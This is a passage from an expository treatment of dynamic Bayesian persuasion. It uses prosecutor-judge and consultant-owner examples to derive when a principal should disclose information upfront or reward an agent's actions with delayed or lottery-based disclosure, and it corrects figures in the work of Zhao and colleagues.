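- **Payoffs are the same in every period.** Suppose the first ruling mattered much more to the prosecutor than the later ones, but not to the judge. A conviction in the first period would then be worth more to her than it cost her in later ones.
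- **Both parties discount equally.** The proof uses the same λ* and p* for the agent's payoff and for the principal's, so both must give each period the same weight.

The argument works for any number of states. With more than two, a belief is a list of probabilities, but beliefs still average to the prior and payoffs are still linear in beliefs.

### When one party is less patient

The repeated ruling shows how much equal discounting matters. Let the prosecutor's discount factor be 1/4 while the judge's stays at 1/2. She now gives the first period a weight of 3/4 and all later periods together a weight of 1/4. Upfront disclosure is still worth 0.6 to her, since it brings the same in every period. The conditional policy is worth

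3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.75.

The judge's incentives depend only on his own discount factor, so he still obeys.

She gains because she and the judge weight the periods differently. He will tolerate wrongful convictions up to a discounted frequency of 0.3, measured with his weights. If they all happen in the first period, he convicts an innocent suspect then with probability 0.6, which reaches his limit (1/2 × 0.6 = 0.3) and is worth 3/4 × 0.6 = 0.45 to her. The first period is the only one that has more weight for her than for him; in the second, her weight is 3/16 and his is 1/4. She therefore cannot do better than to put all the wrongful convictions in the first period, and no policy can give her more than 0.75.

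A principal who is more patient than the agent has no such opportunity. If the prosecutor's discount factor were 3/4, the same conditional policy would give her only 1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.3 = 0.45. She would prefer to give the judge information early in exchange for wrongful convictions later, but once he had the information, he would have no reason to convict wrongfully.

More exactly, the judge must be willing to continue at every date, so from any date on, future wrongful convictions cannot outweigh future rightful ones. If this holds from every date with the judge's weights, it also holds overall with weights that favour later periods more, such as the prosecutor's. The limit of 0.6 then applies to her as well, so she should disclose at the start. In the extreme case, the agent cares only about the current period, so a promise of later information does not affect his choice.

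Liu finds the same dividing line for an agent who can quit a project for good. He notes that economists usually assume the principal is more patient, but the head of a laboratory who is up for promotion may be less patient than a researcher she has just hired. Relative patience also determines the timing of disclosure in *Getting the Agent to Wait* (Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh, 2024), where an expert wants to keep a client engaged for as long as possible. An expert who is less patient than the client says nothing for a while and then reveals everything at once.

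### Which actions to count

The result does not cover the owner in the consultant's story, because he has three actions. It would if only one of the two new products existed. Suppose he could choose only between a0, the product that sells in ω0, and a*, his present product. He would be willing to keep the present product at any belief of 1/2 or more. The signal with the coin toss brings him to a belief of 1/2 with probability 2/3, so it would get him to keep the present product with probability 2/3 in every period. No promise of later information could improve on that.

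With two actions, a* also has to be a best reply at some belief, or the principal can never get the agent to take it. If a† were better for the agent at every belief, step 2 of the proof could hold only if the agent never took a*.

A third action matters only if the agent would sometimes choose it. Suppose the judge could also release the suspect on bail, which gives the prosecutor 0 and the judge 0.4 whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. The judge would never grant bail, because at any belief either convicting or acquitting gives him an expected payoff of at least 1/2. The problem therefore still has two actions for the test, and disclosing at the start is still optimal.

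If the judge's payoff from bail rises to 0.6, he prefers bail to both other rulings when his belief in innocence is between 0.4 and 0.6. The prosecutor must then lower that belief to 0.4 before he will convict based on his immediate payoff alone. Her best upfront signal splits the prior of 0.7 into 0.4 and 1 with equal probability, and her payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Under the conditional policy with δ = 1/2, she asks him to convict at a belief of 2/3, where his best alternative is still to acquit. He also won't choose bail once he knows the truth, so his incentive to obey is unchanged and she still earns 0.6. The conditional policy is therefore better here, though adding a third action does not always have this effect.

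## Three or more actions: what disclosure at the start gives away

The owner in the consultant's story uses information only to choose between the two new products. He launches the first if he learns that the state is ω0 and the second if he learns that it is ω1. The present product brings him 1/2 in both states, so nothing he learns raises its payoff. Information is worth 2/3 to him at the prior, and all of that value comes from quarters in which he doesn't take a*.

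If the consultant reveals the state before the first quarter, she gives him this value and gets nothing in return. He drops the present product at once, and she has nothing left to offer. Even the signal with the coin toss gives away half of the value. Zhao and colleagues explain the failure in the same way, saying that the upfront policy creates a surplus of information but does not extract it from the agent.

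The prosecutor with two verdicts avoids this because her evidence leads the judge to a* as well as away from it. For each rightful conviction, he also makes a wrongful one. The owner has no such offsetting loss, so the consultant has to ask for a* first and give the information afterwards.

### Silence as punishment

The owner will keep his present product to get later information only if he would lose that information by disobeying. The consultant's harshest threat is to stay silent forever, which leaves the owner with m(p) in every quarter.

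Further messages can't lower the owner's expected payoff, because m is convex. For example, suppose a message moves his belief from 1/3 to either 1/6 or 1/2, with equal probability. His best reply then gives him 5/6 or 1, an average of 11/12, compared with 2/3 if he hears nothing.

Li and Lin prove that permanent silence is the only punishment the principal needs in their model, where a new state is drawn at random each period. She can take an optimal policy and replace whatever it does after the agent disobeys with permanent silence. This makes disobeying no more attractive and changes nothing for an agent who obeys. The same replacement works with a fixed state. If the owner believes the threat, the consultant never has to carry it out.

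The threat to withhold information can matter even when the principal discloses a lot. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves between three positions. The principal has useful information for him at the first position, and she wants him to go on through the second to the third. If he thinks only about his current move, she can tell him everything at the first position and earn 6. If he is far-sighted, he keeps going back to the first position for more information, and she earns only 4/3. Once she threatens to stop informing him if he turns back, he goes on to the third.

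### Full disclosure after a delay

In the simplest conditional policy that Zhao and colleagues consider, the consultant reveals the state once the owner has kept his present product for T quarters. If the owner launches a new product sooner, the consultant never tells him anything.

With δ = 1/2, the first T quarters have a total weight of 1 − (1/2)^T, and all later ones together have the remaining (1/2)^T. The owner is willing to start if

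(1 − (1/2)^T) × 1/2 + (1/2)^T × 4/3 ≥ 2/3,

which simplifies to (1/2)^T ≥ 1/5. Two quarters satisfy this, since (1/2)² = 1/4, but three do not. The consultant therefore asks for two quarters and earns 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The owner has no reason to stop halfway, because the reward is closer in the second quarter than in the first. His average from then on is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 4/3 = 11/12.

This policy overpays him slightly. His average from the start is 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 4/3 = 17/24, which is 1/24 more than the 2/3 he could get by ignoring her. He would accept a delay of about 2.3 quarters, but he decides only once a quarter, so she has to round down. (Delayed full disclosure is the best policy in some problems where the agent can quit for good.)

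### A lottery after every quarter

The consultant can avoid the rounding by making the reward uncertain. Each time the owner keeps his present product, she reveals the state at the start of the next quarter with probability α, and otherwise says nothing. This probability is the same in every state, so if she says nothing, his belief stays at 1/3 and he faces the same choice again.

She wants α to be as small as possible, since the disclosure ends his use of a*. Keeping the present product costs him 1/6 this quarter, and knowing the state would bring him an extra 2/3 in every later quarter. When δ is 1/2, the current quarter has the same weight as all later ones together, so he is just willing to go along if

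α × 2/3 = 1/6,

which gives α = 1/4. If V is the consultant's average payoff, then

V = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3/4 × V,

because she gets 1 this quarter and has a 3/4 chance of being in the same position in the next. The solution is V = 4/5. A delay of exactly ln 5/ln 2 quarters, or about 2.3, would have given her the same.

The lottery is also simple to run, because the consultant needs to remember only whether she has revealed the state and whether the owner has obeyed so far. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* gives a related result for environments that change over time, where policies that reduce the past to a promise about the agent's future rewards do as well as policies that use the full history.

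For other payoffs and discount factors, Zhao and colleagues give the best lottery as

α = (1 − δ)/δ × (m(p0) − u(a*, p0)) / (M(p0) − m(p0)),

where u(a*, p0) is the agent's expected payoff from a* at the prior. If v(a*, p0) is the principal's expected payoff from a*, the lottery earns her

V = v(a*, p0) × (M(p0) − m(p0)) / (M(p0) − u(a*, p0)).

The formulas require that α is at most 1. They also assume that a* is not the agent's best action in either state, since otherwise the principal might still earn something after the disclosure.

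When δ is at least 1/5, the discount factor affects α but not V. A less patient owner needs a higher chance of disclosure, but the consultant, who is just as impatient, cares less about losing the later quarters. At δ = 1/5, α reaches 1, and she reveals the state after a single quarter. That quarter now has a weight of 4/5, so she still earns 4/5. If δ is lower, even certain disclosure in the next quarter is not enough to make him keep the present product, whatever he believes, so every policy earns her nothing.

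### When the lottery is the best policy

Zhao and colleagues prove that the lottery is optimal if a* costs the agent the same amount, relative to what the principal gains from it, in both states. Let k0 and k1 be what an agent who knows the state gives up by taking a* in ω0 and in ω1, and let v0 and v1 be what the principal gains from a* in those states. The condition is then

k1/v1 = k0/v0.

The owner gives up 2 − 1/2 = 3/2 in ω1 and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in ω0. The consultant gains 1 in both states, so the ratios are 3/2 and 1/2, and the condition fails. If she gained 3 from the present product in ω1 and 1 in ω0, both ratios would be 1/2. The lottery would then be her best policy and would give her an expected payoff of 4/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3) = 4/3.

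The condition matters because the lottery ends a* equally often in both states, which is a good rule if the owner loses equally from a* in both. In the original table, the owner loses three times as much from a quarter of a* in ω1 as in ω0, so the consultant would rather end a* more often in ω1.

### A ceiling of 8/9

The room for improvement over 4/5 is limited. Let f0 be the discounted frequency with which the state is ω0 and the owner keeps his present product, and let f1 be the same for ω1. The consultant's average payoff is f0 + f1. The owner would get 4/3 if he always knew the state and acted on it, and each use of a* takes him 1/2 below that in ω0 and 3/2 below it in ω1. His average is therefore at most 4/3 − f0/2 − 3f1/2. He can get 2/3 by ignoring her, so any policy he follows must satisfy

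f0/2 + 3f1/2 ≤ 2/3.

f0 and f1 also can't exceed the probabilities of their states, 2/3 and 1/3. The consultant wants f0 + f1 to be as large as possible, so she raises f0 first, because this uses up less of what the earlier constraint allows than raising f1 by the same amount. Setting f0 = 2/3 uses up 1/3, which is half of the allowed amount. The remaining 1/3 allows f1 = 2/9, so f0 + f1 = 8/9.

The 2021 working version of Zhao and colleagues' paper gives a general formula for this ceiling, but the "max" in its second term should be "min". As printed, the formula would give the consultant 14/9, although she could earn only 1 even if the owner never dropped the present product.

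The ceiling is calculated by requiring the owner to be willing only at the outset, so she would earn it if he could sign a binding contract. For example, she could offer to tell him before the first quarter that the second new product would sell, doing so with probability 1/3 if the state is ω1 and never if it is ω0. He would hear this with overall probability 1/9. If he didn't, he would have to keep his present product forever. His expected average would be 1/9 × 2 + 8/9 × 1/2 = 2/3, so he would be just willing to sign.

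Without the contract, this arrangement fails as soon as he hears nothing. His belief falls to 1/4, and at that belief the first new product would bring him 3/4 per quarter, compared with 1/2 from the present one. He has no further information to wait for, so he drops the present product.

Spreading the news over time does not get her to 8/9 either. To reach it, she would need him to keep the present product in every quarter if the state is ω0, so he could drop it only on news of ω1. The total probability of such news is at most 1/3, so the chance of hearing it eventually becomes too small to be worth waiting for, and he switches. This holds for any discount factor. By contrast, when chance draws a new state each period, the principal always has more news to disclose. Li and Lin show that her average then approaches the corresponding ceiling as the agent becomes fully patient and the number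 of periods grows. In their three-action example the ceiling is 0.85, compared with the 0.775 she can average over two periods.

With a fixed state, the best policy that the owner will actually follow earns the consultant 1285/1536, or about 0.837.

### Where the principal loses

All these payoffs follow from one equation, which Zhao and colleagues derive from the agent's total payoff. As in the proof for two actions, let λ* be the discounted frequency of a*, and let p* and p† be the agent's average beliefs when he takes a* and when he takes something else. Suppose he knows the state whenever he takes something else. His average payoff is then

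λ*u(a*, p*) + (1 − λ*)M(p†).

M is a straight line and the beliefs average to the prior, so (1 − λ*)M(p†) equals M(p0) − λ*M(p*). His payoff is therefore

M(p0) − λ*[M(p*) − u(a*, p*)].

He must get at least m(p0). Call the excess c, which is his rent. Setting his payoff equal to m(p0) + c gives λ*, and multiplying this by v(a*, p*) gives the principal's payoff:

V = v(a*, p*) × (M(p0) − m(p0) − c) / (M(p*) − u(a*, p*)).

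The top of the fraction is the value of information at the prior, minus the part that the principal gives away. The bottom is the price of a*, meaning how much less the agent gets from it than he would if he knew the state. For the consultant,

V = (2/3 − c) / (1/2 + p*).

She can therefore lose by leaving the owner a rent, or by having him take a* when he thinks ω1 is likely, which increases the loss from each quarter he takes it.

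In the working version, c also includes a shortfall, which arises if the agent sometimes takes an action other than a* without knowing the state. Permanent silence is the extreme case. It leaves the owner no rent, but it wastes the 2/3 that the information could have been worth to him. The principal can avoid a shortfall by telling the agent the truth once she no longer expects him to take a*, since she doesn't care which of the other actions he takes.

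The table applies the equation to the policies so far and to one more, in which the consultant begins with the coin toss. If the message is "second product", she asks the owner for one quarter of a* and then reveals the state.

| Policy | c | p* | Consultant's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure at the start | 2/3 | none | 0 |
| Coin toss, then one quarter of a* | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Full disclosure after two quarters | 1/24 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
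| Lottery with α = 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 | 4/5 |
| Best policy he will follow | 0 | 0.297 | 0.837 |
| Binding contract | 0 | 1/4 | 8/9 |

(The published paper prints an average belief of about 0.197 for the best policy, but its own payoff of 1285/1536 implies 0.297.)

The coin toss causes both losses. It raises the owner's payoff by 1/3 before he has done anything for her. It also moves his belief to 1/2, which raises the price of a* from 5/6 to 1. At that belief, he demands the whole truth in return for a single quarter of a*.

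Rent can also make upfront disclosure suboptimal when that disclosure earns the prosecutor something. In the example where the judge can grant bail for a payoff of 0.6, her best upfront signal leaves him with a belief in innocence of 0.4 or 1, each with probability 1/2. He then gets 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.8, compared with 0.7 if he ignores her, so she gives away 0.1 of an information value of 0.3. The judge's expected loss from a conviction equals his belief in innocence, which is 0.4 when he convicts, so the equation gives her a payoff of (0.3 − 0.1)/0.4 = 0.5. Her conditional policy leaves him no rent. It raises the average belief at which he convicts to 1/2, so he loses more from each conviction, but she earns 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

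### A present product worth 0.7

In the original table, upfront disclosure earns nothing, so almost any conditional policy beats it. The comparison is closer if the present product gives the owner 0.7 instead of 1/2 and everything else, including δ = 1/2, stays the same.

The owner's best expected payoff without further information, m(p), is now the largest of 1 − p, 0.7 and 2p. Keeping the present product is his best reply at beliefs between 0.3 and 0.35, so a single disclosure can now persuade him to keep it forever. The consultant's best upfront payoff rises linearly from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.3, stays at 1 up to p = 0.35, and falls linearly to 0 at p = 1. At belief p, a* gives the owner 1 + p − 0.7 = 0.3 + p less than he would expect with full information.

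When the prior is 0.1, the best upfront signal moves the owner's belief to 0.3 with probability 1/3 and to 0 otherwise, which earns the consultant 1/3. She could instead ask the owner to take a* for one quarter and then reveal the state. The owner would get 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 1.1 = 0.9, the same as from launching the first new product right away, so he is just willing to accept. This policy earns the consultant 1/2.

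She can't do better at this prior. If his belief were below 0.1, even a promise of the full truth next quarter would not make him keep the present product, so p* is at least 0.1. The value of information is 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, and the equation limits her to 0.2/(0.3 + 0.1) = 1/2.

When the prior is 0.2, the best upfront signal earns the consultant 0.2/0.3 = 2/3. Taking a* for one quarter lowers the owner's payoff by 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and information is worth 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 to him. A lottery that discloses with probability 1/4 is therefore enough to compensate him, and it earns the consultant 0.4/0.5 = 4/5.

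The upfront signals leave the owner no rent at either prior. At 0.2, for example, he gets 2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.8, the same as he would get without them. The consultant loses only because the price of a* is higher. To make the owner prefer the present product for its own sake, she has to raise his belief in ω1, the state in which he loses most by keeping it, to 0.3. This raises the price of a* to 0.6, compared with 0.4 at the lower prior and 0.5 at the higher one under the conditional policies.

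**At a prior of 0.5**, the upfront signal has to lower his belief, which reduces the price of a*. It moves his belief to 0.35 with probability 0.5/0.65 = 10/13 and to 1 otherwise, so the consultant earns 10/13, or about 0.77. The lottery would leave his belief at 0.5, where the price of a* is 0.8 instead of 0.65, and would earn only 0.5/0.8 = 5/8.

| Prior | Best upfront disclosure | Conditional policy |
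|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/3 | 1/2 (one quarter, then full disclosure) |
| 0.2 | 2/3 | 4/5 (lottery) |
| 0.5 | 10/13 | 5/8 (lottery) |

A better conditional policy than the lottery might exist at 0.5, but two constraints together show that none can beat 10/13. The first is that the owner must be willing to take part. Information is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 to him, and what he gives up by taking a* cannot exceed this:

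λ*(0.3 + p*) ≤ 0.5.

The second comes from the prior. The product λ*(1 − p*) is the discounted frequency with which he takes a* and the state is ω0. It cannot be more than the probability of ω0:

λ*(1 − p*) ≤ 0.5.

Adding the two constraints eliminates p* and leaves 1.3λ* ≤ 1, so λ* is at most 10/13. The consultant gets 1 each time he takes a*, so her payoff is also at most 10/13. The discount factor does not appear in either constraint, so more patience would not help.

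With only the first constraint, she could earn more by having him take a* at an even lower average belief. The second constraint prevents this, because to lower the average he would have to take a* more often in ω0, and under the upfront signal he already takes it whenever the state is ω0.

The same proof works at every prior above 0.35. The right-hand side of both constraints is then 1 − p0, so λ* is at most (1 − p0)/0.65, which the upfront signal achieves. Zhao and colleagues state a more general result in their working version but omit the proof. Let ω1 be the state in which the agent loses more from a* relative to the principal's gain, and let p̄ be the highest belief at which a* is the agent's best reply. If m(p) is a straight line from p̄ to 1, upfront disclosure is optimal at every prior above p̄. The result applies to this variant because a1 is the owner's best reply at every belief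 from 0.35 to 1.

It matters which side of the interval the prior is on. Between 0 and 0.3, m(p) is also linear because a0 is the best reply there. Upfront disclosure still falls short at priors of 0.1 and 0.2 because it moves the belief towards the expensive state.

The result also covers the earlier example, where the present product is worth 3/4 and the prior is 1/2. A single disclosure got the owner to keep the product with probability 0.8, and no conditional policy could have earned the consultant more.

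## Computing the best policy that rewards actions with information

The lottery earns the consultant 4/5, and the best policy the owner will follow earns her 1285/1536, or about 0.837. To find that policy, she has to search the rules that link her next message to the record of past messages and actions. The record grows each quarter, so she cannot check the rules one by one. Zhao and colleagues show that she needs to track only two numbers, which makes the search manageable.

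### Belief and promised payoff

The first number is the owner's belief, p. The second is his promised payoff, w, the average payoff per quarter that the policy must give him from now on. If two records lead to the same p and w, the consultant faces the same problem after both, because she has the same information left to disclose and must still provide the same promised payoff.

Contract theorists have long tracked a promised payoff in this way, as Spear and Srivastava did in 1987. In persuasion, the belief is a second number to track. Zhao and colleagues credit Jeffrey Ely with a nearly identical formulation in 2015, which he did not solve.

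The promise must lie between m(p), which the owner can secure by ignoring her, and M(p), which he would get if he learned the full truth. At the start, she has to promise him only m(p0), which is 2/3 in the example.

Let V(p, w) be the highest average payoff she can get from a quarter that begins with belief p and promise w. Each message s has probability λs. It moves the owner's belief to ps, recommends the action as and comes with a promise ws for the quarters after this one. Her problem is then

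V(p, w) = max Σ λs [(1 − δ)v(as, ps) + δV(ps, ws)],

where the sum runs over the messages and she chooses λs, ps, as and ws for each. This is a Bellman equation, which splits a long problem into the current period and everything after it. Her choices have to satisfy three constraints.

1. Obedience: (1 − δ)u(as, ps) + δws ≥ m(ps) for every message she might send. After each message, the owner must do at least as well by following the recommendation as by ignoring her forever.
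2. Promise-keeping: Σ λs [(1 − δ)u(as, ps) + δws] ≥ w. Averaged over the messages, he must get at least what she owes him.
3. Averaging: Σ λs ps = p and Σ λs = 1. The new beliefs must average to the old one.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so she can solve for it by iteration. She puts any guess for V into the right-hand side, computes the left-hand side and uses the result as her next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most δ, so the guesses converge to a single function. With δ = 1/2, ten rounds shrink the error about a thousandfold.

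### The shape of the value function

V falls or stays the same as w increases, because a smaller promise leaves the consultant at least as many policies to choose from. For example, any policy that gives the owner 0.9 also satisfies a promise of 0.8.

V is also concave in p and w together. Suppose she has a good policy for each of two starting points, (p, w) and (p′, w′), and actually starts halfway between them. She can toss a coin and use the first policy after heads and the second after tails. The beliefs and payments then average to those at her actual starting point, so she earns at least the average of the two values.

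These two facts are Proposition 1 of Zhao and colleagues, and they restrict what an optimal policy can look like.

### Why three messages are enough

Suppose a policy asks the owner to launch a new product this quarter and to return to the present one in the next. The consultant earns nothing this quarter, so she would do better to skip it and start next quarter's plan at once. This leaves the owner no worse off, because the later plan is worth at least m(p) per quarter to him and the skipped quarter was worth at most m(p). Under an optimal policy, therefore, the owner never returns to a* after dropping it, although the rules of the game allow him to.

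The sender should therefore tell the receiver the truth whenever she recommends an action other than a*, since this gives him as much as possible of what she owes him.

She also needs only one message to recommend a*. If she had two, she could merge them into one that leads to the average belief and carries the average promise. The owner would still obey, because his payoff from a* is linear in p, so merging leaves it unchanged on average, and m is convex, so merging doesn't raise what he could get on average by ignoring her. Since V is concave, the merger doesn't lower her payoff.

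Finally, she can make the owner just indifferent whenever she asks for a*. If she has promised him more than that requires, she does at least as well by giving him the excess immediately, by revealing the truth with some probability, and continuing with only the rest of the promise.

Propositions 2 and 3 of Zhao and colleagues contain these results. They leave three possible messages: a request for a*, the news that the state is ω0, and the news that it is ω1. Let λ, r0 and r1 be their probabilities and let p′ be the owner's belief after a request. His payoff after a request is m(p′), because he is indifferent. When the policy pays exactly what it owes, her choices must satisfy

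- λ + r0 + r1 = 1
- λp′ + r1 = p
- λm(p′) + r0m(0) + r1m(1) = w.

There are four unknowns and three equations, so the sender has only one choice in each period, which is how to split what she owes the receiver between news of ω0 and news of ω1.

### Where the agent will take a* at all

Before making that decision, the consultant needs to know which beliefs leave room for a request. The most she can offer in return for a* this quarter is the full truth in the next. Zhao and colleagues call the set of beliefs at which this is enough Q1. It contains every p for which

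(1 − δ)u(a*, p) + δM(p) ≥ m(p).

In the example, the left-hand side is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 + p) = 3/4 + p/2. It is at least 1 − p when p is 1/6 or more, and at least 2p when p is 1/2 or less, so Q1 runs from 1/6 to 1/2. Outside this range, the owner is so confident about which new product would sell that waiting even one quarter for proof isn't worthwhile. If Q1 is empty, the principal can never get the agent to take a*, and all policies are equally good.

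Inside Q1, she usually doesn't have to offer the full truth. The indifference promise w(p) is the future payoff that makes the agent just willing to take a* now:

(1 − δ)u(a*, p) + δw(p) = m(p).

For the owner, w(p) = 2m(p) − 1/2. At the prior of 1/3, w(1/3) = 5/6, which is less than the 4/3 that full information is worth to him.

### The four cases of the optimal policy

Let ω1 be the state in which the agent loses more from a* relative to the principal's gain, as in the example. Let qL and qH be the lowest and highest beliefs in Q1. The policy also uses a cutoff q* between them, which is 1/3 in the example. At the start of each period, the principal chooses what to do based on p and w.

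1. **The belief is below qL and the debt is small.** She reveals ω0 with some probability and otherwise raises the agent's belief to qL, where she asks for a*.
2. **The belief is in the middle range and the debt is moderate.** She reveals ω1 with some probability. Otherwise the agent's belief falls to p′, where she asks for a* and promises w(p′). If she owes only m(p), she reveals nothing and asks for a* straight away.
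3. **The belief is above q* and the debt is small.** She reveals ω1 with some probability and otherwise lowers the belief to q*, where she asks for a*.
4. **The debt is too large for any of these.** She reveals the state with high probability. With the remaining probability his belief moves to qL, and she asks for a* one last time.

The boundary between the second and fourth cases is the straight line from m(qL) at belief qL to m(1) at belief 1. In the example, its height at belief p is 2 − 7/5 × (1 − p). If the debt lies above this line, covering it only with news of ω1 would push the owner's belief below 1/6, where he would refuse any request.

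Theorem 1 of Zhao and colleagues states that this policy is optimal when the principal chooses q* correctly. The policy also earns as much as the simpler solutions to the two benchmarks, which are the best upfront disclosure when there are two actions and the lottery when relative costs are equal in the two states.

### Why the policy reveals the expensive state first

In the second case, the policy makes the one remaining decision by using only news of ω1 as the reward. The example shows the gain from this choice. After one quarter of a*, the owner's belief is 1/3 and the consultant owes him 5/6. She could provide this in at least three ways.

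| Payment | Chance that she can ask for a* again | Belief when she asks | Her payoff from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of ω0 only | 5/6 | 2/5 | 0.814 |
| The full truth by lottery | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.814 |
| News of ω1 only | 11/12 | 3/11 | 0.837 |

(The last column assumes that she continues with the optimal policy afterwards.)

News of ω1 helps her in two ways. It is worth more to the owner, because it lets him launch a product that pays 2 instead of 1, so she can give him the value she owes with a smaller chance of disclosure. And when the news doesn't come, he becomes less confident in ω1, the state in which he loses most by keeping the present product, so she can promise him less for the next quarter of a*. If she uses news of ω0 instead, its absence raises his belief in ω1 to 2/5, and she has to promise him more.

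### The consultant's policy, quarter by quarter

The second case requires a little algebra in each quarter. As long as p′ is at most 1/3, a0 is a best reply there and m(p′) = 1 − p′. The equations with r0 = 0 then give

λ = (3 − p − w)/2 and p′ = 1 − (1 − p)/λ.

In the first quarter, the owner's belief is 1/3 and the consultant owes him m(1/3) = 2/3, so she says nothing and asks him to keep his current product. In return, she promises him w(1/3) = 2 × 2/3 − 1/2 = 5/6.

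In the second quarter, she owes 5/6 at belief 1/3. The formula gives λ = (3 − 1/3 − 5/6)/2 = 11/12 and p′ = 1 − (2/3)/(11/12) = 3/11. She therefore reveals ω1 with overall probability 1/12, or a quarter of the time when it is true. If she does, the owner launches the second new product and keeps it forever. Otherwise, his belief falls to 3/11 and she asks for a* again, with a promise of 2 × 8/11 − 1/2 = 21/22.

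In the third quarter, the debt of 21/22, about 0.955, is just under the boundary of 0.982 at this belief, so she can still meet it by revealing only ω1. She reveals ω1 with probability 5/44. With probability 39/44, his belief falls to 7/39, and she asks for a* and promises 2 × 32/39 − 1/2 = 89/78.

In the fourth quarter, she owes 89/78 (about 1.141), which exceeds the boundary of 0.851 at belief 7/39. If she tried to deliver this amount through news of ω1 alone, his belief would fall to 3/131, far below the 1/6 at which he would still agree to a request, so the fourth case applies.

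The full truth would be worth 46/39 to him, which is 1/26 more than she owes. Each time she moves him to belief 1/6 instead, the value he receives falls by M(1/6) − m(1/6) = 7/6 − 5/6 = 1/3. She can therefore do this with probability (1/26)/(1/3) = 3/26, or 18/156. She reveals ω0 with probability 113/156 and ω1 with probability 25/156.

If she made the last request, the owner kept his present product at belief 1/6 in return for a promise of 7/6. That promise equals M(1/6), so she has to tell him everything in the fifth quarter.

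| Quarter | Belief and debt at the start | Chance of a request for a* | Belief after the request | New promise | Chance from the outset that he takes a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3, 5/6 | 11/12 | 3/11 | 21/22 | 11/12 |
| 3 | 3/11, 21/22 | 39/44 | 7/39 | 89/78 | 13/16 |
| 4 | 7/39, 89/78 | 18/156 | 1/6 | 7/6 | 3/32 |
| 5 | 1/6, 7/6 | 0 | none | none | 0 |

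The quarters have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so the consultant's payoff is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 11/12 + 1/8 × 13/16 + 1/16 × 3/32 = 1285/1536.

The policy earns more than the lottery because it shifts a* towards the state where the owner loses less from it. In ω0, he keeps his present product for certain in each of the first three quarters. In ω1, he keeps it with probabilities 1, 3/4 and 7/16 in those quarters. The discounted frequency of a* is about 0.88 in ω0 and 0.75 in ω1, compared with 0.8 in both under the lottery.

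### Two figures to correct

Two numbers in the journal article do not fit this path. One is the average belief p*, which the article prints as 0.197. The corrected figure is 763/2570, or about 0.297. It equals the sum over all quarters of the belief times the chance that the owner takes a* times the quarter's weight, divided by the consultant's payoff.

The article also puts the maximum number of periods in which the agent takes a* in this example at three, although its own path has four. The March 2021 version by Zhao and colleagues has the correct number, four. The error probably comes from the October 2021 version, whose main example gives the agent 3/4 from a* and has a path with three requests.

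### When to disclose something at the start

At the prior of 1/3, the consultant begins with silence, but this isn't always best. Suppose the owner's prior is 1/2. If she says nothing and asks for a*, he demands w(1/2) = 2 × 1 − 1/2 = 3/2, which means telling him the full truth. She gets one quarter and an average payoff of 1/2.

She does better by starting with a signal that reveals ω1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise lowers his belief to 1/3. From a belief of 1/3, she can follow the policy in the table. Her payoff is 3/4 × 1285/1536, or about 0.627.

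This early disclosure gives the owner nothing, so it avoids the mistake that makes upfront disclosure so damaging. The second new product is a best reply at beliefs 1/2, 1/3 and 1, so the signal alone would never make him change his action. His expected payoff with no further messages is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 2 = 1, the same as before. The signal also leaves her with as much information value to bargain with. The remaining information is worth 2/3 to him at belief 1/3 and nothing at belief 1, an average of 1/2, which equals M(1/2) − m(1/2).

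At 1/3, however, splitting the belief into 3/11 and 1 before the first quarter would raise the owner's expected payoff from 2/3 to 5/6 and get her nothing in return, because below 1/3 the first new product becomes his best reply. Her own payoff would fall from 0.837 to about 0.673. She instead sends the same signal in the second quarter, after he has chosen a* in the first quarter in exchange for it.

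This is why the cutoff q* is 1/3. In general, Zhao and colleagues find q* by first computing the value of the policy that uses no initial disclosure anywhere in Q1. Then q* is the highest belief in Q1 at which the principal could not gain by owing the agent more than m(p). At a belief of 1/2, the consultant could gain by owing more. If she owed the owner 1.01 instead of 1, the policy would have her reveal ω1 with probability 0.255 before asking for anything, and she would earn about 0.619 instead of 0.5. Owing more can never help under an optimal policy, so starting without disclosure cannot be optimal at that belief.

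The March 2021 version set the cutoff at 1/2, and later versions corrected it to 1/3. Both cutoffs lead to the same path at a prior of 1/3, but a consultant who used the old cutoff at a prior of 1/2 would start with silence and earn only 0.5.

The consultant must also disclose information at the start when the prior is below Q1. At a prior of 1/12, the owner would refuse to wait even for the full truth. She has to reveal ω0 with probability 1/2, and his belief otherwise rises to 1/6. She then gets one quarter of a* and earns 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

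According to Zhao and colleagues, initial disclosure leaves the agent a rent both below Q1 and above q*. In the consultant's example, the rent is zero in both places because one action remains a best reply at all the beliefs involved. With more actions, the signal could change what the agent does, and he would then gain from it. The principal would accept this loss above q* because a lower belief reduces what she must give the agent in return for later requests. Such a rent can arise only in the first period, because from the second period on the policy gives the agent exactly what he was promised.

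### How long the policy lasts

In the original example, the owner always learns the state by the fifth quarter. To see why the consultant can't keep him waiting longer, suppose she promises a smaller reward than the full truth. Next quarter, she will either reveal ω1 or lower his belief to 1/6, the bottom of Q1, where she can make another request. The beliefs at which he would take a* for this reward form a smaller set, Q2. Repeating the step with the bottom of Q2 gives Q3, and so on.

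For the owner, these sets are:

- Q1: from 1/6 to 1/2
- Q2: from 9/34 to 11/26, or about 0.265 to 0.423
- Q3: from 61/186 to 13/38, or about 0.328 to 0.342
- Q4: empty.

The prior of 1/3 is in Q3, so the consultant can make three requests with only news of ω1 between them, and then there is a small chance of a fourth.

More patience lengthens the process. Starting from a prior of 1/3, the policy gives these results:

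| Discount factor of both parties | Most quarters of a* | Consultant's payoff |
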